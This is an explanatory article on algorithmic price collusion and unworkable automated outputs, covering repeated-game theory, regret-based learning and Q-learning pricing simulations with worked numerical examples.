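# Algorithmic Collusion and Faulty Outputs in Automated Systems Without Human Oversight

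## Collusion and unworkable outputs defined

Businesses and governments now let software set prices, place orders and issue decisions without a person checking each one. Most of the results are unremarkable, but two kinds of unplanned result have worried economists, regulators and engineers. Competing pricing programs can settle on high prices without any agreement between sellers, which economists call algorithmic collusion. Automated systems can also issue results that nobody can use, such as a price no buyer would pay or a demand for a debt that nobody owes.

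Bookselling offers a real example of an unworkable output and a hypothetical example of collusion. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon's marketplace were each setting the price of an out-of-print biology book as a fixed multiple of the other's price. The book reached $23,698,655.93 before one of them noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) imagines two rival booksellers whose managers each adopt a learning program without knowing that the other has done the same. Profits dip slightly at first as the programs try different pricing rules. Prices and profits then rise, and prices settle above their earlier competitive level, so both managers are delighted and keep the software.

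No program malfunctions in either story. Each one does what its owner set it to do, and the trouble lies in the combined result, which nobody looks at. Both stories also contain a *feedback loop*, a chain in which a system's output returns, directly or through other systems, as its own input: one seller's price feeds the rival's program, and the rival's new price comes back. On Amazon the loop drove the price up until a person stepped in. Harrington's loop comes to rest by itself, at a price that suits both sellers. (Faulty results do not always need a loop. A single program with bad data can bill the wrong person unaided.)

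An *unattended system* is software whose decisions take effect without a person approving each one. An *unworkable output* is a result that nobody can carry out or that no sensible person would accept. A *pricing agent* is any program that chooses a seller's price, whether it follows a fixed rule or uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. A *repricer* is a simple pricing agent that sets prices by a fixed rule based on rivals' prices, as both Amazon sellers' programs did.

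### Price competition among four sellers

Whether a price is too high depends on what one compares it with. Economists use two benchmarks, and a small artificial market makes both concrete. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses this market to see how language models price against one another. Four sellers offer similar but not identical products. Each has a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, of 1.00. All four choose their prices at the same moment, round after round. A cheaper product draws more buyers but never all of them, since some people prefer a dearer one, and some buy nothing at all. Economists call this pattern logit demand, and it has a formula. Seller *i*, charging price pᵢ, sells to a share of buyers

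qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)]

and earns a profit of (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the sum runs over all four sellers, and the lone 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers; a smaller number would make them switch more readily.

Suppose all four sellers charge 1.33. Each serves just under a quarter of the buyers and earns about 0.0815 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.25 wins customers but makes less on each, and its profit falls to about 0.078. A seller that raises its price to 1.45 loses so many customers that its profit falls to about 0.076. No seller gains by changing its price alone. A price with this property is called the *Nash price*, after the mathematician John Nash, and is the competitive benchmark. It is above cost because the products differ, so a seller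 that charges slightly more than its rivals still keeps some of its customers. A *supracompetitive price* is any price above the Nash price, whatever its cause.

If one owner controlled all four products, that owner would charge 2.05 for each and earn about 0.20 per product, roughly two and a half times as much. The price of 2.05 is the *monopoly price*, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Buyers pay more at this price, and almost 24% of them go without, compared with fewer than 2% at 1.33.

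Four independent sellers would all like to charge 2.05, but each has an incentive to undercut the others, which ordinarily protects buyers. If one cuts its price to 1.50 and the other three don't, its margin on each sale halves, but its share of buyers rises from 19% to 68%. Lee puts its profit at 0.34, up from 0.20, while each rival's profit drops to 0.08. If each seller keeps choosing the most profitable price given what the others charge, prices fall to 1.33, where no further cut raises profit.

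Most markets with high prices sit somewhere between the two benchmarks, and researchers want a number for how far along they are. The usual one is the *collusion index*, which places actual profit on a scale from 0 (profit at the Nash price) to 1 (profit at the monopoly price):

index = (actual profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

If all four sellers charge 1.60, each earns about 0.143, and the index is (0.143 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.51. The sellers gain about half of the extra profit a monopolist could add, although the price has moved only a little over a third of the way from 1.33 to 2.05. In the table below, the values at 1.33 and 2.05 are Lee's, and those at 1.60 and 3.00 follow from the same demand formula.

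| Price charged by all four | Profit per seller | Buyers who buy nothing | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (Nash) | 0.08 | 2% | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.14 | 5% | 0.51 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 24% | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.03 | 93% | −0.40 |

In the last row, the price of 3.00 is far above the monopoly price, but the index is negative because nearly all the buyers have left. A negative index can therefore result from either fierce competition or excessively high prices, and telling them apart requires looking at the prices.

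Another measure is *regret*, the extra profit a seller would have earned by choosing better prices, holding rivals' past prices fixed. It measures the incentive to undercut and deliberately ignores how rivals would have responded. Regret is zero at the Nash price. If all four sellers have been charging 2.05, the best single price against those rivals would have been about 1.60, for a profit of about 0.355, so each seller's regret is about 0.15 a round.

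### High prices and collusion

A high index shows that sellers are doing well, but not why. If the government imposed a price floor of 1.60 on the four-seller market, the index would be 0.51 without any coordination. Harrington uses a price floor to argue that economists should not equate collusion with high prices. By his definition, firms collude when their strategies contain a reward–punishment scheme, in which rivals respond so that a firm does well in future if it keeps its price up and badly if it does not.

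In his simplest example, each seller starts at the high price, stays there as long as everyone else does, and switches permanently to the competitive price once anyone has cut. If all four sellers follow this rule at 2.05, a seller that cuts to 1.50 gains 0.14 in that round and loses 0.12 in every later round, so its losses exceed its gain after two rounds of punishment. Unless the seller cares very little about the future, it does better to keep its price at 2.05.

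*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) separates two requirements for collusion in the theory of repeated games. The response to a price cut must make the cut unprofitable, and the threat of that response must be credible, meaning that carrying it out is the best course for the sellers who made it. A threat to return to a price of 1.33 is credible because no seller can gain by charging anything else while the others charge 1.33. A threat to give the goods away forever would not be credible.

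Prices can also rise without any threats or punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers whose programs estimate demand from past sales, then charge the price that looks best. Each program experiments independently, but the sellers' prices come to move together. A seller that raises its price then seems to lose few customers, because its rivals' prices rose too, and this leads to supracompetitive prices.

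Does the distinction matter? A buyer pays 1.60 either way. It matters a good deal for forecasting, though. Calvano and Calzolari, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, report the sceptics' argument that high prices in simulations may just reflect a failure to learn the competitive price, in which case better software should make the problem fade. High prices that rest on credible retaliation have no such cure, since a cleverer program would see even more clearly that undercutting does not pay. (Calvano and Calzolari's own simulations led them to disagree with the sceptics.)

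The line is also less clear in practice than in the definition. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) ran learning algorithms against each other in a two-seller market and found that learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Where punishments did not support the high prices, a seller could typically gain only on the order of hundredths of a percent by cutting its price. Those markets strictly fall short of collusion, but a seller seems unlikely to undercut for so little.

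Economists distinguish two kinds of collusion by how sellers achieve it. *Explicit collusion* rests on an agreement reached by communicating. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices up without communicating, because each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) lists what sellers need to sustain either kind: a common policy, a way to monitor whether everyone follows it, and a way to punish those who do not. Communicating makes it much easier to settle on a common policy, but it also leaves evidence, and competition law generally prohibits agreements rather than collusion as such.

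### Four routes to algorithmic collusion

*Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, by the competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), provides the most widely used classification of the ways software can be involved in collusion. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the main British competition regulator, still relied on it in *AI and collusion* (March 2026).

In the simplest form of algorithmic collusion, people form a conventional cartel and use software to carry out their agreement faster. Ezrachi and Stucke call this the Messenger. In a 2016 case, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to implement the agreement.

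In *hub-and-spoke collusion*, competitors coordinate through a shared supplier, such as the vendor of a pricing program, and need no contact with each other. The legal news site Mondaq gives the example of Eturas, a Lithuanian online booking platform that capped travel agents' discounts to customers at 3%. In a more troubling version, competitors send their private data to a vendor whose program then recommends a price to each of them.

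In Ezrachi and Stucke's Predictable Agent scenario, each firm designs its own program to react to the market in a way that rivals can foresee, for instance by matching any price cut at once. There is no agreement or hub. *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), their note for the OECD, stresses that a fast enough response deprives the discounter of any significant extra sales. In the four-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 0.34 if its rivals are slow to respond. If all three match the cut immediately, it earns about 0.12, less than the 0.20 it earned before. The cut is then unprofitable from the start, without anyone having to make a threat.

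The remaining route is the one Harrington's booksellers took, which Ezrachi and Stucke call the Digital Eye. People give the programs a goal, such as maximum profit, and the programs arrive at high prices by trial and error. When learned rewards and punishments sustain those prices, this is *autonomous algorithmic collusion*, meaning collusion by pricing agents that no person designed or told to collude. Calvano and Calzolari find it the most worrying possibility because it leaves no trace of concerted action. There are no emails to seize or meetings to prove, and possibly no one at either firm knows about the collusion.

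The routes can overlap. If several competitors bought the same learning program from one vendor, it would be unclear whether high prices came from the shared supplier or from the learning.

### Degrees of human involvement

"Without human oversight" can mean several things, which engineers and regulators distinguish by the person's position relative to a decision loop. A human *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* watches the system run and can intervene. When the human is *out of the loop*, nobody approves decisions or watches the system. Anderson and Fort (2022) trace the history of these labels in *Human Where?*. Unattended systems, as defined above, include both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems, because in both the decision takes effect before a person reviews it, if anyone does.

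People may not check an automated system's output until long after it has gone wrong. The biologist Michael Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that when a member of his lab went to buy a copy of the Amazon book, the cheapest new one already cost $1,730,045.91. The price later rose more than tenfold.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* also name a *human-in-command* approach, usually understood as the power to decide whether and how to use a system. Harrington's managers have that power because they chose the software, review its performance, and can switch it off. But they judge its performance by profit, which collusion increases.

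Unlike collusion, an unworkable output usually looks wrong to anyone who sees it. It also usually harms the system's owner, if only through a lost sale, so the owner wants to find it. Even crude tools help with this. A *circuit breaker*, an automatic rule that halts or slows a system when a measured quantity passes a limit, could have stopped the Amazon price at a hundred dollars. But the damage may come before anybody looks, and some unworkable outputs are exceptions to this pattern. For example, a letter demanding payment of a debt that nobody owes can look like any other letter, and some recipients will pay.

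A collusive price can look ordinary. A price of 1.60 would not trigger any sensible limit, and a manager asked to approve it would have no reason to refuse. An outsider could not tell much from the price alone either. If each seller's cost were 1.27 instead of 1.00, 1.60 would be the Nash price, and the same four prices would be evidence of healthy competition. The owner gains from the collusion and has little reason to look for it, so detection falls mostly to regulators, customers and researchers. One of their tools is the *screen*, a statistical test that searches market data for patterns typical of collusion. It has to work on prices that are individually unremarkable, often without the cost figures that would distinguish collusion from competition.

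## The theory of high prices without an agreement

If the four-seller market lasted a single round, every seller would undercut and no price above 1.33 would hold. But real sellers compete day after day. Economists model this as a *repeated game*, in which the same sellers set prices each round and can base them on what happened before. A seller may then keep its price high because undercutting would gain it less profit now than it would lose once its rivals responded.

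### How patient sellers must be

The outcome of that comparison depends on how much a seller values later profit. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a round later. A seller with a δ of 0.9 values a profit of 1.00 in the next round at 0.90 now, and the same profit two rounds away at 0.81.

Suppose the sellers follow Harrington's rule, with the monopoly price until somebody cuts and the Nash price for good after that. Let M be a seller's profit per round at the monopoly price, N its profit at the Nash price, and D its profit in the one round when it makes the best possible cut. A seller that never cuts earns M in every round, which is worth M/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts earns D once and N ever after, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the price up is at least as good when

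δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N).

In the four-seller market, M is 0.2011 and N is 0.0815. The best cut, to about 1.60, gives a D of 0.3552. The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.1541/0.2737, or about 0.56.

Almost any business meets this condition. A firm that borrows at 10% a year and changes its prices daily has a δ of about 0.9997. Even if its rivals took a full year to respond to a cut, its δ would be about 0.91. Sellers can sustain a more modest price with an even lower δ. If all four charge 1.60, a seller's most profitable cut is to about 1.41, which raises its profit only from 0.143 to 0.164, so a δ of 0.26 is enough.

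The argument requires that nobody knows which round will be the last. If everyone knew, they would all undercut in that round because no punishment could follow. The threat of punishment would then deter nobody in the round before, since prices would fall anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

### The folk theorem

A much more general result is called the *folk theorem* because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. If sellers are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than its profit at the Nash price. In the four-seller market, this covers every common price from just above 1.33 to about 2.70. Prices above 2.05 are worse for both sellers and buyers than 2.05 itself, but even at 2.70 each seller earns slightly more than the 0.0815 it would earn at 1.33. The sellers could also take turns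 undercutting each other or divide the profit unequally. Charging 1.33 in every round remains an equilibrium however patient they are.

The folk theorem therefore establishes which outcomes can last, but not which one a market will reach. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) make the same point about repeated-game theory in general in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. This gap is especially important for pricing programs. An executive who knows the market can work out that a price of 2.05 would suit every seller and that a price cut would start a price war. A program that starts with no knowledge of demand has to find both the price and the threat by trial and error, so the outcome depends heavily on how it learns.

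### External regret and swap regret

Computer scientists classify learning programs by the kind of regret they avoid. Both kinds hold rivals' past prices fixed. *External regret* compares a seller's actual profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. *Swap regret* compares it with the result of choosing a replacement for each price the seller used, and making that replacement every time the price came up. If the seller charged pₜ in round t while its rivals charged rₜ, and u is its profit, then

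external regret = max over p of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ)

swap regret = max over φ of Σ u(φ(pₜ), rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ)

where φ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each price. Swap regret is never the smaller of the two, because a seller may choose the same replacement for every price. A *no-regret* program is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever its rivals do, and such programs exist for both kinds.

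The difference matters most when two sellers offer identical goods. The cheaper seller serves every buyer, and if their prices are equal, they split the market. If one seller's price is well above cost, the other can charge a cent less and take all the customers, so the competitive price is within a cent or two of cost. Suppose the goods cost nothing to supply, buyers will pay up to $4, and both sellers charge $1, $1, $2 and $4 in four successive rounds. The table gives one seller's profit per buyer.

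| Price both charge | Actual profit | Profit at a fixed $1.99 | Profit at one cent less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.99 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.99 |
| $2 | $1.00 | $1.99 | $1.99 |
| $4 | $2.00 | $1.99 | $3.99 |
| Total | $4.00 | $3.98 | $7.96 |

No fixed price would have earned either seller more than the $4.00 it actually made. A constant $0.99 would have earned $3.96, and a constant $3.99 would have sold only in the last round, for $3.99. The sellers therefore have no external regret, and they could repeat this pattern forever at an average price of $2, half the monopoly price. Their swap regret is large, though, because each could have nearly doubled its profit by charging one cent less in every round.

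Sellers without swap regret cannot stay in such a pattern. Whenever a seller charges the highest price that either of them uses regularly, the rival is charging the same or less, so the seller would earn more by replacing that price with some lower one. A program that avoids swap regret must therefore stop using that price. The next price down is then the highest, and the same argument applies again until prices are close to cost.

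*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu et al., 2026) proves two results for any market in which demand does not rise with price. If two sellers have equal costs and no swap regret, each ends up earning on average at most the margin of a single price step, such as a cent. If they avoid only external regret, there is always some pattern of prices in which each earns at least 3% of what a monopolist would. In numerical examples, the most profitable such pattern gives each seller about 37%.

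The high-price half again shows only that high prices are possible, since it requires two programs whose prices happen to follow such a pattern. The prices of ordinary programs often don't. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two sellers reach competitive prices if both use programs from a common family that favours whichever prices would have done best on average so far. These programs guarantee only low external regret. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, most standard learning programs also reached competitive prices, but UCB kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

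Prices can also take a long time to become competitive. When neither program in those simulations calculated what other prices would have earned, the market took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle, or 68 years at one price change an hour.

### High prices without threats

If low swap regret leads to competitive prices, regulators could use it as a standard. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) bases its definition of non-collusion on low swap regret. One advantage of this standard is that a seller can meet it whatever the other sellers do. The next question is what happens when only one seller meets it.

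Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied this case with two sellers of identical goods. The goods cost nothing to supply and buyers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the *learner*, commits to a no-regret program. The other, the *optimizer*, then chooses how to set its own prices. The optimizer can do very well by drawing its price at random each round from a fixed probability distribution, ignoring what the learner does.

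Suppose the optimizer picks its price at random between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely. A learner that charges p undercuts it with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.50. Because the odds never change, a no-regret learner must end up charging 0.50 in nearly every round, or its regret would keep growing. It then earns an average of 0.25 a round. The optimizer makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.50, which earns it an average of 0.125 a round. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, while competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

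With better odds, the optimizer can push prices much higher. Let its price exceed p with probability 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 up to 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 wherever it prices in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Once the learner has settled there, the optimizer charges the top price in about 37% of rounds, when the learner makes the sale, and undercuts it in the rest. Each seller earns about 0.37 a round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found these values numerically. The minimum profits they prove are far smaller.)

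Prices will be high even if the optimizer doesn't use the exact odds, as long as it earns at least as much as it would with uniformly random prices. Whenever the optimizer profits, the learner does too. To average a profit of c, the optimizer must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 in every round and made at least half the sales in those rounds, so a no-regret learner averages a profit of at least c²/8.

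Neither seller has a reason to switch programs. The learner is already making its best reply to the optimizer's fixed odds. If the learner has no swap regret, no other program would earn the optimizer appreciably more than the best fixed odds do. The two programs therefore form an equilibrium even if the sellers choose them at the same time.

This is a problem for the definition of collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment. Economists who use that definition have generally attributed high prices without such a scheme to a failure to maximise profit. Here both sellers are maximising profit, and the optimizer cannot punish anyone because it never observes its rival's price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to expand. The learner would lower its price if the optimizer undercut it in every round, and a defender of the old definition could argue that this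 acts partly as a threat. But any competitive seller reacts to falling prices, and a ban on threats could hardly cover that.

Hartline rejects the idea that this is collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, he argues that collusion requires two parties, so a single seller must always be able to avoid it. He would permit only programs without swap regret, which would rule out the optimizer's. Against the learner's price of 0.98, the optimizer could have earned 0.97 a round instead of 0.37 by always charging 0.97, so even its external regret is about 0.60. It could not have earned all of that extra profit, however, because the learner would not have stayed at 0.98. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, adds that a seller can have regret "just to be kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

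*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a weaker standard, which requires programs to avoid only external regret, would not prevent supracompetitive prices, because a rival can manipulate programs that meet it into charging them.

The result is more fragile with three or more sellers. Maiti and colleagues prove that if all the sellers offer identical goods and have equal costs, two sellers without swap regret are enough to reduce everyone's profit to almost zero.

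### Reasons for doubt

Having more sellers also makes collusion harder when the threat is a price war. Each seller has a smaller share of the market at the monopoly price, so it has more to gain by taking its rivals' customers. The same demand formula can be used to calculate how patient sellers must be to sustain collusion, depending on how many there are.

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price |
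|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 0.75 |

Still, even ten sellers who reprice daily would easily be patient enough to keep prices high, so impatience alone cannot explain why markets with many sellers tend to be competitive. The number of sellers matters more when they merely avoid external regret. The most they can earn together falls exponentially as sellers join, and in Maiti and colleagues' calculations it is negligible with more than five sellers.

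Differences between sellers can be a greater obstacle. Each seller has to meet the patience condition, so one impatient seller can undo a price that all the others would keep. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds in a two-seller model that unequal patience reduces the set of collusive outcomes.

Unequal costs can remove the lower-cost seller's incentive to collude. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods, one at a cost of 0 and the other at 0.40, and the share of people who buy falls steadily from 100% at a price of 0 to zero at a price of 1. The low-cost seller's monopoly price is 0.50 and its rival's is 0.70, so they prefer different prices. In open competition, the low-cost seller can charge just under 0.40, sell to 60% of buyers and earn about 0.24. If it shared the market equally at 0.50, it would earn only 0.125. Because it earns more by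 competing, the threat of a return to competition would not deter it from undercutting a shared price.

Sellers must also be able to see when somebody has cut. Keppo and colleagues show that a seller with poor data on its rival's prices cannot reliably detect a cut, and therefore cannot credibly threaten to punish one. Delay is the smaller part of the problem. If rivals in the four-seller market took 30 rounds to notice a cut, the required δ would rise from 0.56 to 0.98, which is still low for daily prices. False alarms are worse, since a fall in sales could mean either a secret discount or a slow week. If sellers start a price war after every slow week, high prices will rarely last, but if they ignore slow weeks, undercutting becomes safe. (This objection is weaker online, where software can often read rivals' prices directly.)

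Finally, the sellers have to settle on one of the many outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Four identical sellers have an obvious target in 2.05, but only if they know the demand formula, and unequal sellers may have no obvious target. A conventional cartel would choose a price at a meeting. Without a meeting, one seller has to raise its price first. If it moved alone from 1.33 to 2.05, its profit would fall from 0.08 to 0.02 a round until the others followed. Few managers would accept that for long. A learning program may take such losses routinely, because it tries prices at random to learn how much profit each one brings.

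## Simulations with learning algorithms

Most simulations of autonomous collusion use *Q-learning*, a simple form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The program starts with no knowledge of demand or of its rival. Calvano and Calzolari, with Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, published the founding experiment in 2020, and nearly all later work has extended it or disputed what it proves.

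### How Q-learning works

The program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, which in Calvano and Calzolari's experiment means the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round, and each column is a price the program could charge next. Each entry estimates the total profit, present and future, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. In most rounds the program finds the current row and charges the price with the highest entry. It then sees its profit and corrects that single entry:

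new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row)

The learning rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience, and δ is the discount factor. Calvano and Calzolari's main settings were α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

Suppose two sellers face the demand formula from the four-seller market and both charged 1.78 last round. One seller's table has 6.45 for staying at 1.78 and 6.50 for cutting to 1.62. The first entry is roughly the value of earning 0.32 a round forever. The second is higher, so the program cuts its price and earns 0.354 instead of 0.322. But the highest entry in the row for the new prices is 6.00, because the rival has usually lowered its own price after such cuts. The entry for cutting becomes 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.43. This is below 6.45, so the next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the program will stay at that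 price.

A program that always chose the price with the highest entry would never learn about prices it had not tried. Q-learning programs therefore sometimes charge random prices, but less often over time. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price in round t was exp(−0.000004t), which is 100% at the start, 37% after 250,000 rounds and below 2% after a million.

A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will find the best strategy, given enough trials. This isn't guaranteed when two programs learn at the same time, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Economists therefore have to run simulations to see which strategies the programs learn.

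### The founding experiment

Calvano and Calzolari simulated two sellers with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Each seller's program chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. They tested every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 rates at which random trials became less frequent, running 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

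Nearly all sessions reached that point, but they took from about 400,000 rounds to several million. The average in the middle of the range was 850,000 rounds, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings, and 0.85 at the main settings. It fell but did not vanish when Calvano and Calzolari made the market less favourable to collusion.

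| Market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost cut by half | 0.76 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

The programs priced almost competitively when punishment could not work, which is evidence against the sceptics' suspicion that they had just failed to learn how to compete and were not colluding. With a δ of 0.35, too low to sustain the monopoly price, the index was 0.16. It was also low when the programs could not remember past prices.

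The better-known evidence is the *forced-deviation test*. After learning had ended, Calvano and Calzolari made one seller charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round. Both programs then resumed setting prices from their tables. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both prices returned to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut had been. In more than 95% of sessions, the cut lost money for the seller that made it.

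After a small forced price cut, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering. Calvano and Calzolari argue that this pattern makes sense as punishment but would be odd if the system were merely returning to its resting point.

Their sellers set prices at the same time, which is unlikely in practice. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning sellers of identical goods take turns instead, with each program seeing only its rival's current price. When the programs had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high price that neither could profitably abandon, and if one was forced to cut its price, the other retaliated. With more prices available, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle restarted. Neither seller was usually making its best reply in these cycles,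 but average prices were still above Klein's competitive benchmark. That benchmark is demanding because competitive sellers who take turns also go through price cycles and earn some profit, about half the monopoly level when there are seven possible prices.

### What a forced price cut proves

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that strategies with no reward–punishment scheme can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* examines this objection using 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and Calzolari's market. The original result held. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

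The researchers, Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso, then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its own price, to about 1.51 on average, much as it did after a price cut. The recovery was also less informative than it looked, because in 914 pairs all 225 possible situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took nearly three times as long.

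A response to price rises does not rule out collusion, since a punishment rule may treat any departure from the usual price as a breach. The kind of price cut used in the test is a more serious problem, because cutting for one round and then returning to the old strategy is a poor way to exploit a rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each program's finished table, and it raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stayed high because the programs had never tried such a plan, and a smarter rival could have profited from one.

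Calvano and Calzolari had found almost nothing to exploit. At their main settings, both programs were playing best replies in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not playing one was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the gap to the alternatives considered in each calculation. As they read it, the earlier calculation covers only a single change of price from the usual path, while theirs allows a whole new strategy. Training also accounts for some of the difference. Calvano and Calzolari had trained their programs until the strategies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with only five pairs, the average gain was still 10.4%.

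The programs also did badly against unfamiliar rivals. In one test, the 2,048 programs faced a seller that followed Harrington's rule of permanent punishment, and 77% undercut it within four rounds and so lost the high price for good. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and switched learning off, their price-based version of the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

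This bears on whether firms could train colluding programs in advance. Calvano and Calzolari had run a similar test in which the programs kept learning. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. They still needed tens of thousands of rounds at real prices, which would take weeks even if sellers repriced every minute.

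### Too little exploration

Another explanation for the high prices is that the programs stop experimenting too soon. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin placed Q-learning programs in a market modelled on energy trading, where sellers can store stock and sell it later. Prices again ended up above the competitive level. According to Klein, dividing the storage among more programs or adding one that aimed to benefit consumers partly disrupted the learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than to any sophistication in the programs. It also proves that Q-learning sellers can become locked into supracompetitive prices once they stop experimenting, and calculates a minimum probability of this happening.

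Den Boer and his co-authors reduced the market to two prices, the Nash price and the higher monopoly price, so that they could check every possible pair of strategies. Each seller earns 0.34 a round if both charge the monopoly price and 0.22 if both charge the Nash price. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 0.37 and the other earns 0.12.

Only three strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use them. One is always to charge the low price, and another is Harrington's rule. The third, *win-stay-lose-shift*, charges the high price after any round in which the sellers' prices matched and the low price after any round in which they differed. A seller that cuts its price therefore faces one round of low prices before both sellers return to the high price.

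Frequent random prices would keep setting off these punishments, so the collusive strategies work only once random prices are rare. Harrington's rule is an equilibrium when fewer than about 52% of prices are random, and win-stay-lose-shift is one when fewer than about 29% are. Den Boer and colleagues varied how fast the random prices faded and counted how often the programs ended up with either collusive strategy.

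| Rounds until 29% of prices are random | Runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 123 | 1% |
| 1,231 | 16% |
| 12,309 | 46% |
| 123,086 | 54% |
| 1,230,860 | 55% |

Too little exploration can explain accidental high prices, but not all high prices. Permanent experimentation at a high rate prevents collusion, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of Q-learning in which a large enough share of random prices had that effect. But when experimentation is going to end, a longer period of it produces more collusive equilibria. Calvano and Calzolari similarly found that profits tended to be highest, and best replies most common, where the programs had explored extensively.

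Accidents were common, though. About 53% of the runs in den Boer and colleagues' main set ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium of any kind, and some of these runs had high prices.

They also object that collusion takes too long to learn. With a δ of 0.95, profit 100 rounds away is worth less than 1% of profit today, so collusion that begins after hundreds of thousands of rounds adds almost nothing to the discounted profit the program is meant to maximize. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. A firm that repriced every minute would want a δ much closer to 1, but Calvano and Calzolari found that the index starts to fall at such values because Q-learning itself works badly.

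### Correlated price trials

Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied sellers that ignore each other's prices, so neither can punish the other. Each used *UCB* (upper confidence bound), a program that scores every price and charges the one with the highest score. The score is the price's average profit so far plus a bonus, which is larger for prices the program has seldom tried.

Hansen, Misra and Pai varied the amount of random noise in demand. As Klein explains their result, when there was little noise, the two programs rated the same prices as promising and began to try them at the same time. Neither learned that undercutting would be profitable, so they ended up with supracompetitive prices.

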